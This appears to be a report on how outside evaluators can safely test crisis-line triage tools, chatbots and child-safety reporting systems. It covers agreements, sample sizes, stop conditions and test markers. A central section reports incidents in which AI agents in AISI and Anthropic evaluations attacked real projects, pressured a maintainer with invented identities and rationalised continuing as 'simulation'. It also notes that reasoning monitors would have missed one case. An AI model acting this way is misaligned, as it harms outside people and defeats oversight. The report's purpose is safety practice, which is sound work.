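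A rule that allows no misses is hard even on a good tool. One that truly misses 0.3% of urgent messages would fail the 299-message test more often than it passed. Extra messages cost little on a copy once someone has written them, so the evaluator can use a larger sample and allow a miss or two. Each row of this table supports the same claim, a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence:

| Misses allowed | Messages needed | Chance that a tool with a 0.3% miss rate passes |
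|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 2 | 628 | 71% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before starting. If they plan 299 messages, see one miss and then continue to 473, a tool with a 1% miss rate has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. The sample should also include ordinary messages, because a tool that marked every message urgent would never miss an urgent one.

The messages have to differ in more than wording. If 299 messages are rewordings of 30 originals, and the tool treats all versions of an original alike, the evaluator has in effect run only 30 tests. Thirty tests with no misses support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10%.

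The bound also applies only to the kind of messages in the sample. If clinicians write all 299 in standard English, finding no misses is not evidence that the tool works for callers who use teenage slang. A tool could miss half the messages from a group that sends 2% of all messages and still have an overall miss rate of 1%. To make the 1% claim about each group, the evaluator needs at least 299 messages from each.

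The calculation doesn't hold for someone who adapts, because it treats each message as a random draw. A person trying to get past a grooming detector can watch what happens and try again. If one message in 1,000 gets through, a random test of 299 messages would find no failure about 74% of the time, but a persistent offender could keep looking for a message that works and then reuse it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that even expert teams may overlook new methods, and that people may discover the most dangerous ones only after release. The agreement should therefore limit adversarial work by hours, and the evaluator should report the failures without calculating a failure rate from them.

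Some live testing is still useful because NIST warns that a copy usually differs from the real system in ways that can hide faults. Ten live conversations can show whether messages reach the queue with the right rank. Ten is too few to measure accuracy well, since ten conversations without a miss support only the conclusion that the miss rate is below 26%.

NIST suggests testing in the evening to avoid busy periods. That suits an office, but evening could be the worst time to test a crisis line, whose own records are a better guide to scheduling. The clause on timing should also set a maximum rate of testing and refer to the stop conditions, which are the events that pause or end a test.

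### Personal data and its deletion

Invented messages contain no caller's data, but live tests record how individual counsellors responded to a stranger who deceived them. NIST says that organisations should use the results of such tests to improve security and not to single people out. A crisis line can have the evaluator replace counsellors' names with codes. It can also promise not to use the transcripts for discipline, because counsellors have good reason to resist the test without that promise.

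Real messages from the archive would make a better sample than invented ones, and scoring them on a copy of the tool would delay nobody. Crisis services already review conversations afterwards. WSFL reports that the company Lyssn and the call centre Protocall received a $2.1 million federal grant for a trial in which AI assesses recordings of helpline calls. But people who write to a crisis line are asking for help and may not have agreed to take part in research. If the line uses its archive, its own staff should run the messages through the copy and give the evaluator only the scores. The sample would still leave out people who gave up before a counsellor judged how urgent their message was, and some of them may be among the most urgent cases the tool missed.

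The agreement also needs to define "delete", since NIST says that simple deletion isn't enough because recovery software can bring a file back. NIST also says that some organisations don't let outside testers keep any data after the final report. That would leave the evaluator without evidence if the vendor later disputed the results. A fair compromise is for the evaluator to keep the invented messages, the scores and a log of when each message was sent, and to erase everything else by a fixed date. The operator needs the same log to remove test conversations from its statistics and any training data.

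### Contacts

The agreement should name a contact and a deputy at the operator, the vendor and the evaluator, with phone numbers that somebody answers throughout the test. Email would be too slow to stop a counsellor from calling an ambulance for an invented caller.

NIST recommends a signed form that testers can show to police. The Iowa testers had written authorisation, but the county arrested them. The court administration later apologised to the sheriffs and supervisors of two counties for the confusion. Written authorisation works best when the person reading it can quickly reach someone whose authority they accept.

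Contacts also need to keep a shared record of complaints. Rauws told Michigan Public that NEDA had notified Cass earlier in 2023 about an unsuitable answer from the generative feature. Thompson said she didn't know which incident Rauws meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen output from the new feature months before the public complaints, and a shared record would have included that person's name.

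### Liability

If a permitted test crashes the triage tool for an hour, the vendor may want the evaluator to pay, while the evaluator may argue that a tool that fails so easily was already defective. NIST says outside testers should accept some of the risk and may be responsible for damage, and that lawyers can add terms to limit liability.

Requiring evaluators to cover all losses without limit would exclude most university teams and nearly all individual researchers. A more reasonable clause makes evaluators liable for what they do outside the rules, and makes the operator and vendor bear the cost of faults that permitted tests expose. The clause should also specify who pays for counsellors' time. None of these terms affects the claims of a caller who is harmed during a test.

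### Changes during the test

If the vendor repairs the tool after 150 of 299 messages, the evaluator has two small tests of two different systems. Even if neither test shows a miss, each supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 2%. But a crisis line can't leave a dangerous fault in place to protect a sample. The vendor should make urgent repairs at once and tell the other parties the same day, and the evaluator should restart the count. Other changes can wait until the test is over.

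An evaluator may not notice that a system has changed unless someone tells them. After reading replies from the eating disorder chatbot Tessa, Fitzsimmons-Craft could only guess at what had happened. She suggested an error, a bug or "a feature turned on", according to KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*. The charity that runs a system may not know either, so the agreement has to require the vendor itself to give notice. The Daily Beast's *NEDA Was Unaware About Chatbots AI Upgrade Before It Went Rogue* reports that Cass added the AI component to its chatbots in general. A vendor that updates many customers' products at once can easily forget that one of them is being tested.

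The evaluator can detect some changes by scoring the same 50 messages every day, although stable scores don't prove that nothing has changed. The clause should also cover the weeks before and after the test, because NIST warns that administrators sometimes tighten their settings for an assessment and loosen them afterwards.

The evaluator's plans can change too. NIST says that testers normally need written permission from the person who signed the rules before deviating from them. Evaluators often ask for more time. Charnock and colleagues describe an investigation at OpenAI by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, that was planned for two days and took six. They recommend continuous assessment and accept, only as an interim step, reviews that end once the questions are answered. But a small charity needs a fixed end date, which the parties can extend in writing.

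### What ends the protection

Charnock and colleagues say an agreement has to specify when its legal protection stops. Otherwise, an operator that dislikes the results could treat one message sent five minutes late as a breach that cancels the whole safe harbor.

The consequences of breaking a rule should depend on what the evaluator did. An evaluator who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within a day should keep the agreement's protection. One who deliberately commits a forbidden act should lose protection for that act, and one who continues after an order to stop should lose it for everything done after the order. Earlier work that followed the rules should always stay protected, even after the agreement expires. The parties should also name an outsider to decide disputed cases, since the operator has a stake in the outcome.

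Unfavourable findings should never end the protection. Charnock and colleagues would also preserve any legal right to blow the whistle. The parties can settle publication rights separately.

### Terms that do not fit a charity

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have roughly the same access as a developer's own risk assessors. At a crisis line, such access could let outsiders read suicidal people's messages, even though testing the triage tool doesn't require it. The Frontier Model Forum's rule that assessors should receive only the minimum information they need is better for those messages.

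The Forum's rule is less suitable for the vendor's settings and records of changes. The Forum's members are the companies that decide how much access to give, so they have an interest in keeping the minimum low. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant any request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they explain any refusal. If this 'grant or explain' approach had applied to Tessa's settings, an evaluator could have asked whether the chatbot was able to compose new answers.

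Some of the other terms would require a large staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, background checks, a permanent team of evaluators and a dedicated employee to coordinate their work. NEDA's helpline had six paid employees, according to VentureBeat. A charity of that size could manage a fixed test and a follow-up after major changes, especially if it reused a standard contract.

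A charity that rents a tool may also have little influence over its vendor. A laboratory can usually give an evaluator access to its own model, but a vendor may refuse to give the charity a copy of the tool or to announce changes to it. The charity should ask for both before it signs the contract, when the vendor still wants the sale.

### A worked scope for a crisis line

Tidewater Text Line is an invented charity that rents a triage tool from an invented vendor, Marlow Systems. The tool marks each opening message as urgent or ordinary. A university team wants to know how often it marks an urgent message as ordinary. Their agreement could fit on one page:

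| Clause | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Parties | Tidewater (operator), Marlow (vendor) and the university (evaluator). All three sign. |
| System | Triage version 4.2, English messages, urgent threshold 0.30, no generative features. Marlow keeps a copy for two years. |
| Entry points | The copy, through one account per tester. The live text number, from two listed phones. Webchat, case notes, the backup centre and Marlow's other customers are off limits. |
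| Methods | Invented messages only. No real names or addresses, no child in danger, no automated messages to the live number, no contact with other services. Testers identify themselves if a counsellor asks or begins to call for help. |
| Volume on the copy | 628 different urgent messages, with up to two misses allowed, and 600 ordinary ones. Two clinicians must agree on each label beforehand. Then 40 hours of adversarial work, with results reported separately. |
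| Live volume | Ten conversations of up to 30 minutes, at most one an hour, Tuesday to Thursday, 10:00 to 14:00, and only if the mean wait in the previous hour was under two minutes. Stop conditions are in Annex A. |
| Data | Codes replace counsellors' names. The evaluator keeps the invented messages, scores and log, and securely erases everything else within 30 days of the final report. Tidewater removes test conversations from its statistics and training data. |
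| Contacts | Tidewater's shift supervisor, Marlow's duty engineer and the lead evaluator, each with a deputy, answer their phones throughout the live tests. |
| Liability | The university pays for five hours of counsellors' time and for damage caused by forbidden acts. Tidewater and Marlow bear the cost of faults that permitted tests expose. Callers keep all their rights. |
| Changes | Marlow makes urgent repairs at once and gives notice the same day. Other changes wait. Any change to the ranking restarts the count on the copy. Marlow scores 50 reference messages daily on the copy and the live model, outside the queue. All three parties approve amendments in writing. |
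| Protection | Tidewater and Marlow will not sue, report or ban testers who follow these terms. Accidental breaches reported within 24 hours stay protected. A deliberate breach loses protection for that act, and ignoring an order to stop loses it from then on. A named outside lawyer decides disputes. |
| Dates | 1 March to 30 April 2027. Protection for work done in this period does not expire. Publication terms are in Annex B. |

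## Keeping tests away from real callers and real investigations

A message to a crisis line goes through a model and a queue before it reaches a counsellor, who may then call an ambulance. A test that covers more of this chain reveals more, but it can also harm more people. Evaluators and operators have five main options, listed here from safest to most dangerous:

| Type of test | Tests the score? | Tests the queue? | Tests the human response? | Who could be harmed |
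|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past messages | Yes | By calculation | No | People whose private messages staff reuse |
| Copy with nobody behind it | Yes | If the copy includes it | No | Nobody, unless the copy can still send alerts |
| Silent run on live traffic | Yes | By calculation | No | Users whose warnings nobody reads |
| Marked test in the live service | Yes | Yes | Partly, because staff know | Callers who wait longer |
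| Unmarked live test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Callers, counsellors and anyone they alert |

An evaluator should start with the safest test and move to a riskier one only for a question that the safer tests can't answer. The same order works for child-safety systems, with a moderator in place of the counsellor and a clearinghouse in place of the ambulance.

### Replay on past data

In a replay, the operator runs old messages through the model and compares the scores with what staff later recorded. If the operator kept the arrival times, it can also work out the queue the model would have produced and see who would have moved up or down.

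A replay can't show how people would have reacted. If a chatbot gives a new reply to the second message of an old conversation, the user's third message still responds to the old reply, so everything after that point is unreliable. The archive also contains few attacks, because most of the people in it weren't trying to fool anything. And a good score means little if the vendor trained the model on the same messages. Only a platform or another body that may lawfully hold abuse images can run a replay that uses them.

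### A copy with nobody behind it

The evaluator can send a copy of the system as many invented messages as the agreement allows, including hostile ones. If the copy includes the queue and the screens that counsellors use, the evaluator can also check that an urgent message moves to the top of the queue and stays there. The evaluator can't use the copy to find out whether a tired counsellor on a night shift would notice the message.

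The main danger is a test copy of the system that keeps its outside connections. Engineers may copy the live system's settings, which can include the address for reports to a clearinghouse or the phone numbers of users' trusted contacts. The test copy then sends real alerts about invented people. It is safer to build the copy without any outside contact details and then add fake recipients, such as a mailbox that records each alert, so the evaluator can check whether the alert went out and what it contained.

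### A silent run on live traffic

In a silent run, which engineers call shadow mode, a new model scores each real message as it arrives, but the scores don't affect the queue. The operator learns how the model performs on the real mix and volume of messages. The run takes longer when real cases are rare. At Cerebral, about one message in 200 was a crisis, so collecting 299 crises would take about 60,000 messages, or some 18 days of its traffic. Because the evaluator sends no messages, a silent run reveals little about deliberate attacks.

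Running a model silently can also cause harm. Suppose the silent model flags a message as suicidal while the old system leaves it at the back of the queue. If nobody reads the silent scores, the sender could die even though the model flagged the message correctly. If a clinician reads the score and steps in, the run is no longer silent, and the comparison between the two systems becomes less reliable. A crisis line should accept that. The clinician can record what each system did before acting, which preserves most of the comparison.

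Child-safety platforms have a similar problem. If a moderator opens a file that the silent classifier flagged and sees apparent CSAM, a US platform has to report it, so the platform needs enough moderators before the run starts.

### Marked tests in the live service

US emergency call centres have a working procedure for marked tests. Businesses with complex phone systems need to check that a 911 call from their building reaches the right centre and shows the right location. *Making a Test Call to 911*, from the Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency (PEMA), tells them "DO NOT simply call 911!" They have to contact the county's centre first, and some centres limit test calls to certain dates or times because of staffing or call volume. NASNA, an association that supports state 911 programmes, also directs testers to their local centre. This strictness is reasonable because the federal government's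 *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that non-emergency requests already overload the system.

In the Tennessee Emergency Communications Board's *How to Test Your Telephone With 911*, the tester first phones the 911 centre's non-emergency line and asks to run a test. The call taker may ask questions to confirm the tester's identity and rule out a real emergency, and may postpone the test if the centre is busy. When the tester dials 911, they immediately say that it is a test, then check the address and phone number with the call taker. Bandwidth, a phone carrier, advises testers to ask whether the call taker has a few moments, and to hang up if not.

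The centre can therefore refuse a test when the tester asks and again when the call arrives. The second chance matters because the centre may have become busy in the meantime. The Tennessee board warns that mobile calls sometimes go to a neighbouring centre, where nobody expects a test.

Some checks don't need a call taker. Unitel Group's *How do I test that my Emergency Calls to 911* directs its phone customers to 933, where an automated message tells them their caller ID number and whether their location is set up properly. A crisis line could similarly offer evaluators a number that passes a message through the live software, then automatically returns the message's score and the place it would have had in the queue.

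A 911 test call shows that the route works, but not how a call taker would treat a frightened caller, because the call taker knows nobody is in danger.

### Test reports that never reach the police

Child-safety platforms can go further and send test reports to a separate destination. Coop is free, open-source software from ROOST, a non-profit that makes safety tools for online platforms. Moderators use it to review suspected CSAM and report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. According to ROOST's *NCMEC CyberTipline*, one setting on the Coop server decides where every report goes. If it is set to "production", NCMEC treats the reports as real and can pass them to police. If it is blank or has any other value, the reports go to a test system and NCMEC discards them.

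Other barriers support this one. NCMEC issues separate logins for the test and production systems, and it can revoke the login of a platform that sends production reports from software NCMEC hasn't approved. Coop labels test reports in its own database, shows them only to the reviewer who submitted them, and doesn't ask the platform to preserve evidence for them. Boostport's *Cyber Tipline* (2026), a software package that connects to the same NCMEC system, offers a similar safeguard to programmers who don't use Coop. They must choose testing or production when they set up the connection, and the sample code uses testing. The package also lets a sender who notices a mistake retract a report instead of finishing it.

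Coop's default protects police from test reports, but real reports could be lost. If an engineer misspells the setting on a live server, or forgets to change it back after a test, reports about real children could go to the test system, where NCMEC would discard them. Coop wouldn't send the platform a request to preserve the evidence, and most colleagues wouldn't see the reports on their dashboards. The separate logins might produce an error that someone notices, but ROOST leaves operators to make sure the setting and the login match. Every test should therefore end with a check that the live server is back in production mode.

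The setting also applies to the whole server. ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting* describes an earlier design in which the review queue determined where a report went, so a platform could in principle have run a test queue beside a real one. Now the platform needs a second server for tests. If an evaluator instead uses a test account on the live server, a real report will be sent unless the moderator decides against it.

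Testers should also use accounts created for testing. According to ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)*, Coop collects everything a user has ever uploaded into a single review job, so an employee who tested from a personal account would expose any family photographs they had uploaded to a moderator. Since ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, reports have also automatically included IP address data, which could lead police to the tester if a test report left the test environment.

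### How a test marker can fail

A test message needs a marker that is visible to anyone who might act on the message but hidden from the model. If the word "test" appears in the text, a triage tool may rank the message lower than it would rank the same words from a real caller.

More capable systems can work from subtler clues. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked an AI agent in a restricted environment to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. Some of the clues came from names in the network settings. That agent had tools and instructions to explore, so the result is weak evidence about a classifier that sees only a few lines of text. But even a simple model might learn from a pattern such as one phone prefix shared by all the testers. To check whether such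 a marker affects the model, an evaluator can score the same messages with and without it on a copy of the model and compare the scores.

Staff can miss a marker too. It may appear on the supervisor's screen but not the counsellor's, or disappear when a conversation moves to a backup centre with different software. Staff can also misread a marker. An email published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, criticised the "Generative AI" label on CyberTipline reports. NCMEC's documentation defines the label as content believed to be AI-generated, but Amazon's reports concerned material in AI training data. A marker should therefore include instructions for the reader, for example "Invented case. Do not call emergency services."

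The worse mistake is for a counsellor to treat a real caller as a test. This is more likely when tests are frequent, or when the marker that identifies a test is a phrase a real caller might use. The crisis line should accept the marker only from a short list of phone numbers, and counsellors should treat every doubtful case as real. Testers also need an agreed way to say that they themselves are in danger, in case the work brings on a real crisis.

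On a child-safety platform, an abuser could exploit an account whose reports are never sent outside the organization. The operator should limit this exemption to a few named accounts, log everything they do, and withdraw it on the day the test ends.

### Unmarked live tests

Only an unmarked test can show how a counsellor treats someone they believe to be in danger. It also puts the most people at risk, so a small control team at the operator has to know about it and be able to end it.

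A test should stop before it reaches anyone outside the operator. A tester can end an invented crisis as soon as the counsellor begins to arrange help, since by then the evaluator knows how the counsellor responded. On a platform, the control team can hold any report about the test account after the moderator files it. The team must hold only those reports, because delaying a real one could leave a child in danger.

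### Stop conditions

The parties agree stop conditions in advance so that nobody has to debate whether to halt a test while a caller waits. The agreement between Tidewater Text Line, Marlow Systems and the university left these conditions to Annex A, which could read:

| Event | What happens | Who watches |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more real people are waiting, or one has waited over two minutes | Pause. The tester identifies themselves and frees the counsellor. | Tidewater's shift supervisor |
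| A test delays or misdirects a person in danger, or a tester sees a real conversation | End. Tidewater checks on the person affected. | Shift supervisor and testers |
| Anyone sends a report or request for help about an invented case to an outside service | End. The supervisor phones the recipient immediately. | Shift supervisor |
| A test reaches someone who has no part in it | End. The lead evaluator explains and apologises. | Lead evaluator |
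| The ranking changes or the tool fails | Pause until all three parties agree to continue. | Marlow's duty engineer |
| One of these watchers can't be reached | Pause. | All three |

The queue limit uses the number of people waiting now, because an hourly average reacts too slowly. In the earlier queue model, a line with ten counsellors has two or more people waiting about 4% of the time at 12 contacts an hour, and 54% of the time at 18. As intended, the limit would therefore rarely interrupt tests when the line is quiet and would block them more than half the time when it is busy.

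Any counsellor, engineer or tester should be able to halt the test without giving a reason. It should restart only when all three contacts agree. A caller could die if the test is halted too late, whereas an unnecessary halt means losing an hour of testing. The person who watches the queue shouldn't also be answering messages or be someone who needs the results.

### AISI's incident in July 2026

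Agreed limits don't help if nobody monitors the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AISI learned this in a cybersecurity test unrelated to vulnerable people. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by giving AI agents a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models.

Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. But AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks in order to measure the models' full abilities. It set no explicit limits on what the agents could do online.

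Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No agent broke out of its virtual machine or needed to, because the internet connection was already open.

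On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI later disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. The activity had begun up to three days before the alert, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

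AISI found no resulting real-world harm and gives much of the credit to people outside the test. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm.

The agents went out of scope partly because the task was hard and because, in some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also did so in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. The runs weren't isolated from one another either, and later agents found and used public messages and accounts that one agent had left.

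OpenAI's account differs slightly. According to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, the company said its model's two actions consisted of going online in ways the main prompt prohibited. Both accounts could be true if the prompt prohibited certain connections but set no rules for how to treat people online.

Clearer instructions might not have been enough. In October, AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that this didn't lower the rate of attacks, and that the model sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. AISI found similar behaviour in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in similar scenarios. But some models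 are much less prone to it. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

A short trial might not have given a warning. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the others came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. At that rate, three trial runs would show none of these actions about half the time.

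Before publishing its account in August, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, about the incident and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind. AISI also contacted others who were affected and said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, whose scope the two were still settling. AISI says staff will have to justify internet access for each evaluation, network controls will be more precise, and live monitoring will be able to block out-of-scope actions. It is also adding checks that each task has a permitted solution. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar cases. By 1 October, AISI had made some of the security changes, but not all.

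### Anthropic's four incidents

The internet connection was deliberate in AISI's case but a mistake in Anthropic's. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts when it disclosed in July that its models had hacked three outside organisations during evaluations. That search missed some files, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious (Anthropic, 2026).

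One outside partner had built all four evaluations. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but the partner's misconfigured environment allowed it. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. The incidents covered seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised the internet was real, but carried on in most of Anthropic's replays. Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence otherwise, and published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

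Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Both explanations can be true. Anthropic still believes that properly isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents, and a well-behaved model would have stopped even with the connection open.

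Its experiments on monitoring are more useful to other evaluators. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour in the company's tests. But another kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors should check what leaves the environment, regardless of what the agent says about the environment.

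### Automated evaluators near vulnerable people

An evaluator could use an AI agent to write hundreds of test messages, send them to a triage tool and adapt them to the results. AISI's and Anthropic's incidents suggest that instructions alone won't reliably keep such an agent within its scope, but they don't show that it is likely to exceed it. The models in those incidents were carrying out cyberattacks without their usual filters, and sometimes had no permitted way to succeed. AISI says it is unclear whether the same faulty reasoning would appear outside cybersecurity tests.

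The same technical fix works here and is easier to apply. AISI wanted internet access for realism, but an agent testing a copy of a triage tool needs to reach only that copy and the systems that run the agent. The evaluator can block every other address and, before each run, try to load an outside website from inside the environment. If the site loads, the run doesn't start. This check takes seconds and would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations.

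In AISI's case, the software maintainer limited the damage to the project by being suspicious and refusing, but a crisis line counsellor can't safely refuse a message about suicide. A conscientious counsellor will spend longer on it and may call an ambulance. An agent can also act much faster than a supervisor can react. If it sent one message a second to the earlier example line, it could occupy all ten counsellors in ten seconds. The agent's software therefore needs a hard limit on messages, and a person should conduct any live conversations, as Tidewater's ban on automated messages to its live number requires.

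On a social platform, an agent testing a grooming detector could message a real child. The platform should create test accounts that can contact only one another, and enforce this itself instead of relying on the agent's prompt. Opus 4.7's confusion over a company name suggests that invented details are also a risk. Before a test begins, someone should check that its names, addresses and account handles don't belong to real people, and use phone numbers reserved for fiction.

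## Unannounced tests and the evaluator's independence

In an unmarked test, counsellors or moderators don't know which contact is invented, but a few of their managers do. Some evaluators instead open an ordinary account, run the test and tell the operator only once they have results. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on who could be harmed, but also on whether an evaluator who asks permission can stay independent.

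### The case for saying nothing

A crisis line operator that knows when a test will happen can easily prepare for it. In the earlier queue model, two more counsellors on the busy line would cut the mean wait from about 20 minutes to under three. A manager could add them for the week of the test and remove them afterwards, and the evaluator would publish the shorter wait. A vendor could also lower the threshold for marking messages urgent that week, which would make the tool look better if the evaluator counted only missed emergencies.

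Preparing for a test is a problem when the operator later reverses the changes. If the operator repairs a fault before the test and leaves the repair in place, users benefit and the evaluator loses only a finding. An operator can easily change staffing and thresholds for a week and then change them back, but would find it hard to improve a model's answers to several hundred unseen questions for that week only. An unannounced test therefore matters most when the evaluator is measuring how a staffed service performs, which is also where a test can do the most damage.

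Covert tests can find faults. When the Government Accountability Office tested the Veterans Crisis Line in 2015, four of the 14 texts it sent got no reply. A manager who expected the test would probably have checked the text service first.

Asking permission also gives the operator a say in the terms of the test. The operator can leave the weakest feature out of scope or insist on approving the results. It can also take months to answer, which prevents the test if the evaluator's grant runs out first.

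Finally, people need to know how a system behaves in ordinary use. A parent deciding whether a teenager should use a chatbot learns little from a test of a specially prepared account. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne similarly argued, at the workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), that adversarial testing works better the more closely it resembles real use.

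### The case for telling the operator

Only the operator can see how many people are waiting. An evaluator who phones a crisis line in secret can't tell when the queue has filled up, so stop conditions are useless to them. Someone who can see the queue therefore needs to know about the test, even if no one trusts the operator's management.

A secret test also deceives counsellors without the agreement of anyone responsible for them. If a counsellor keeps worrying about an invented caller, nobody at the crisis line can tell them the caller was not real, because nobody there knows which caller was invented.

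Unannounced testing also limits an evaluator's access. An outsider can see that a chatbot failed to show a hotline number, but not whether the classifier missed the message or other software dropped the alert. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a company's own tests or whether it softened or withheld bad results. They call for auditors to have deep access to confidential information, which nobody can get without the company knowing. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits, but they are right about what an outsider can't see.

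The operator may also be able to explain a strange result, but the evaluator can ask for that explanation after the test, when surprise no longer matters.

### Three outside tests of chatbots

Three recent tests show how much an evaluator can learn without the company's help. The largest was *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. It measured how 25 AI models reply to people in crisis. NPR, the American public broadcaster, looked for ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which can alert a person the user has chosen if the chatbot detects a serious safety risk. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds for *Fake Friend* (2025).

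| Test | Method | When the company learned of it | Human responder reached? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues, October 2026 | 718 scripted conversations, three runs on each of 25 models | No sign of advance notice | No | No public sign yet of a change in response |
| NPR, September 2026 | A reporter and a first-time user looked for the feature and asked ChatGPT about it | No sign of advance notice; OpenAI answered NPR's questions for the story | No | OpenAI said it was working on a voice version and on when to suggest the feature |
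| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2025 | Three teenage accounts, then 60 prompts sent 20 times each | OpenAI saw the report the day before publication | No sign of one | New model and parental controls, but the test's influence is unclear |

Since these tests apparently reached no counsellor, the main argument for warning the operator hardly applies to them. Their weaknesses lie elsewhere.

#### DistressBench

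Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of each conversation. An AI model drafted a checklist for each conversation of what a good reply should do. A clinician then revised each checklist, and 88.5% of the drafted items were reworded. Three other AI models judged the replies. The median model tested satisfied 71.4% of the checklist by weight, and the best satisfied 88.4%.

The models fully recognised the crisis in 36,337 test conversations, but in 12,824 of those (35.3%) they missed *at least one* step that the clinicians had specified for getting the person help. Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of the 12,824 and found that the models offered no route to human help at any point in only 5.5%, and none in the final reply in 18%. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, which summarises a report in TIME, therefore overstates the failure when it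 says that in about 35% of test conversations the models noticed distress but offered no useful resources.

Assuming the models offered a route to help whenever they met all the clinicians' criteria for resources, they offered none at all in about 2% of recognised crises and none in the final reply in about 6%. Most of the other failures were incomplete or generic advice where the clinician wanted something specific, such as a particular crisis service. That is still a weakness, but a much smaller one than the news story suggests.

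Scale AI's test also differed slightly from ordinary use because it reached the models through an API, the connection that programmers use, rather than through the companies' apps. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, including 34% of conversations in which a person grew steadily more agitated but under 1% of those about planning a suicide. A filter that blocks replies to agitated people would be a serious flaw, but Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the gateway between Scale AI and the model, and they note that app users may never encounter it. Anthropic could probably have resolved this without compromising the test.

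#### NPR's search for Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact works only if the user has set it up beforehand. NPR's first-time user opened an account and chose a voice, and ChatGPT never mentioned the feature. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after the reporter corrected it.

OpenAI explained that the feature isn't available in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. This explanation is useful to readers because it accounts for part of what NPR saw, but it doesn't address the complaint that most people would learn about the feature too late. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally the company would offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

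Neither tester acted out a crisis, so the test shows that the feature is hard to find but doesn't show how ChatGPT treats someone in danger. Testing that could trigger a real alert, so the evaluator's trusted contact should be a colleague who knows about the test.

#### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test

The group's researchers registered accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and held conversations of up to two hours about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent each of their 60 prompts to the API 20 times, and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) to be harmful.

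The 53% figure is less precise than the number of responses suggests. With 1,200 independent responses, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But if ChatGPT tends to answer a given prompt the same way each time, the effective sample is closer to 60, and the margin is closer to 13 points. The prompts also asked for harmful things, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. And the 1,200 responses came through the API, not the teenagers' accounts, so they don't measure any protection that depends on a user's age.

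The researchers switched off the setting "Improve model for everyone" on the teenagers' accounts, which should have kept the invented conversations out of OpenAI's training data. Other secret testers should take the same precaution.

According to *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), OpenAI said it was still refining how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations but didn't directly address the findings. The day after publication, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, which was the one the group had tested. The timing was surely a coincidence, since a new model takes much longer than a day to build. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, but by then the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company, so it is hard to credit the test for that change.

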